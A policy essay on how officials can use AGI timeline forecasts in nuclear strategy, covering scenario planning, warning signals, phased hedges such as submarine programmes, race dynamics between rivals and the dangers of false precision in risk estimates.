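In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise officials to put less weight on probabilities and treat AGI forecasts as a source of scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they could prepare for AGI arriving within a few years in the same way. Language models drafted most of the paper, and researchers directed, checked and revised the text, so it is better read as a synthesis of existing views than as new evidence.

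Officials can easily list more plausible and serious scenarios than they have the budget to address. To choose among them, they still need a rough idea of which are more likely or which a measure would change most. Sarma and colleagues partly meet this objection by asking for conditional forecasts, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. They point out that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening is of little help to an official who does not know whether her actions could change it.

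More than 60 people from government, industry and research discussed AI and nuclear weapons at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026. The published account gives no probabilities or dates. It recommends that officials specify the system, the nuclear function it would affect and the role left to people before judging the risk. Officials would then apply one test to software that predicts when a missile part will wear out and another to software that advises a president. This is the best of these approaches for deciding which uses to permit today, but it helps little in deciding whether to spend billions on a danger that might arrive in 2045.

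*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) starts from uncertainty about the route to AGI. It recommends that, whatever course AGI takes, the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack means surviving it before retaliating, instead of launching on warning.

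The main disagreement is therefore about what numerical estimates should be used for. Hellman wanted an estimate of the overall risk, the National Academies prefer to compare risks, and the Carnegie Endowment wants estimates presented with the disagreement behind them. RAND and the Federation of American Scientists offer ways to begin before anyone agrees on an estimate. An official can combine these approaches by using scenarios to decide what to examine, relative risks to choose between measures, and a rough estimate of the overall risk to set the budget.

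### Measures worth taking at any date

Some measures would be useful even if AI gained no new capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists recommends special tests for AI in nuclear systems, covering false alarms, deliberate deception and how well people and software work together. It also recommends clear limits on AI's role in launch decisions, and regular exchanges between AI developers and people who understand nuclear operations. Militaries already have reasons to do all of this, and most of it could begin within a year or two.

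The same account slightly overstates the case when it calls such measures "no-regrets steps". Testing takes scarce specialists away from other work, and a badly designed rule could delay software that would help operators spot a false alarm. But the measures cost little compared with a new submarine. The Federation of American Scientists suggests starting with maintenance, logistics and the search for software flaws. It also proposes "firebreaks" to stop a tool approved for one of these jobs from gradually taking on a role in warning or targeting without new tests and a new decision.

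Research on verification should also start early because it takes so long. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Miles Brundage notes that past arms control agreements needed years of negotiation and technical work before inspectors could check them. A government could fund this research now without committing to a treaty. The history of hotlines also supports starting early, since the superpowers set one up only after the Cuban missile crisis showed how badly they needed it.

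### Measures that wait for a signal

Officials can delay a three-year measure until they see a signal, provided they choose the signal in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest two examples: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress.

Both signals concern the AI stage, so they would not warn officials of a capability that existing AI could already support or show whether a military was building the hardware. Officials would also have to watch the later stages, for instance by counting the radar satellites that pass over missile bases or checking whether a sensor that works in a laboratory has passed a sea trial. Data centres are large enough to observe, but Brundage doubts anyone could tell from the outside whether one was doing military or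 civilian work.

Indicators also become outdated. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading AI tests often stop being informative within two years because models score close to the maximum. A ministry that chose a single test in 2026 might therefore have nothing useful to track by 2029. Sarma and colleagues want several indicators and more frequent reviews, since an annual assessment could be too slow if AI advanced quickly.

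They also warn against trip wires that automatically set off a particular response. AI has already passed professional examinations and many other milestones without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what each one meant. A sensible compromise would be for a signal to require officials to decide by a fixed deadline, without dictating what they decide. The ministry could prepare designs, contracts and legal powers beforehand, so that the decision would not use up the time gained by the warning.

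### When a hedge is worth its price

Expensive measures with long lead times are the hardest to decide on. Sarma and colleagues advise that security policy should respond to demonstrated capabilities and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would be far worse than setting up tests too early. This argument is convincing for tests, which are cheap, but much weaker for a fleet of submarines. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case reasoning can justify almost any level of spending.

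A government can sometimes save time later by starting only part of a programme now. Suppose the 12-year programme consists of five years of design, which costs relatively little, and seven years of construction. The navy starts the design now but begins construction only when the design is ready and the AI stage is over. The chance that the capability arrives by the time the submarine is ready is 28 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if the navy commits to the full programme now and 44 per cent if it waits before starting any work.

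Construction would begin after 5, 6 or 15 years. With a 15-year wait, the navy would have a decade after finishing the design to learn whether it needed the submarine. Whether this delay is worth an extra 9 percentage points of risk depends on the cost of construction and on what else protects the deterrent. A country with missiles on trucks and in silos as well as at sea can accept more risk to its submarines than one that has only submarines.

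Real programmes are harder to divide. During a long pause, designers and skilled workers may leave and the design may become outdated. Keeping a shipyard ready can also cost a lot. The comparison is still useful because officials often present only two choices, full construction or doing nothing.

### Can early action provoke the race it fears?

If a government announces that it must prepare for a rival's decisive breakthrough by 2035, the rival may conclude that it has to move first. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in the dominant outcome each sabotages the other. A single-shot game leaves out reputations and future dealings, so the result shows how a race could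 go wrong but not how likely that is. The paper's later models add repeated dealings and the possibility of a first strike.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs about timing also affect advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought was available. Those who believed that the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. In a real crisis, an overconfident early date could push officials toward the same kind of response.

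James Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming strike reliable, and he argues that being second to develop it would not justify panic or very costly and dangerous policies. If he is right, fear of losing the race is more dangerous than losing it. But a government that followed his advice completely might have too little time to protect its forces if he turned out to be wrong.

Officials can reduce this problem by choosing measures that rivals have less reason to fear. A backup communications link helps a country retaliate but does little to help it attack first. A large missile shield could help with both, so a rival has more reason to fear it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Even resilience can look threatening, since sending more submarines to sea protects them but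 also puts more missiles within range. Governments would have to explain such changes, and rivals might not believe the explanations.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI to dominate them. It finds this very difficult if rivals are sure that the United States will gain the advantage and exploit it, but more feasible if they are uncertain. A wide range of dates may therefore help, because a rival that is unsure when the United States would gain the advantage has less reason to attack before then. Uncertainty can also be dangerous. AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

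Waiting can also provoke a crisis. If a government has neglected slow measures when a threat appears, the only quick ones left may be dangerous, such as launching on warning. Early, modest preparation is safer if it keeps leaders from having to resort to such dangerous measures.

### False precision and hidden numbers

Officials have good reason to distrust exact probabilities. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest, a spread that an average would have concealed. Carnegie recommends giving estimates of nuclear use to at most one significant figure, with a measure of the uncertainty.

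That rule would change the table of invented AI effects. The three cases in which AI permanently doubles the risk, from year 5, 10 or 20, would all become "about 10 per cent", while the fivefold increase would become "about 20 per cent". The table would still show the effect of a larger multiplier, but no longer the effect of the date. The decimals are useful for checking the arithmetic, but an official should not base a decision on them.

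Leaders tend to use probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. If an adviser would rather give no number and says only that nuclear use is "possible", the leader is left to supply one. Former Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that fear of Russian nuclear use was one reason the United States hesitated to send long-range weapons to Ukraine, and that even a rise in the probability from 5 to 15 per cent would be extremely serious.

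Asking people for numbers can also expose disagreements they don't know they have. At the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, most participants said it was very hard to predict how a crisis would escalate. Yet their estimates implied, on average, a 70 to 75 per cent chance that an all-out war would follow the single path each considered most likely. For every crisis, the participants between them chose at least five different paths. The workshops may have exaggerated how confident participants were in their chosen paths, because they had to estimate the chance of each step in sequence but could leave out the chance of skipping steps.

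A leader could ask each adviser separately how escalation would happen, as well as how likely it is. Two advisers who both say "10 per cent" may be worried about different events, and a policy that prevents one may do nothing to prevent the other.

### Questions for anyone who offers a range

1. What happens at the end of the range? It could be a successful test, regular military use, a rival's belief that the system works or a change in the chance of war.
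2. Did you estimate both ends, or did someone choose an end date before the study began?
3. How likely is the capability to arrive before our slowest protective measure is ready, and how likely is it never to arrive?
4. Which stage makes the range so wide, and what could we observe in the next two years that would narrow it?
5. By how much would the capability multiply the annual risk of nuclear war, and how long would it take countermeasures to bring the risk down again?
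6. How far apart were the individual estimates, and did people who gave similar dates expect the same sequence of events?
7. If the range is wrong, what is the most likely reason?
8. What would our rivals do if they believed the earliest date, or saw us preparing for it?
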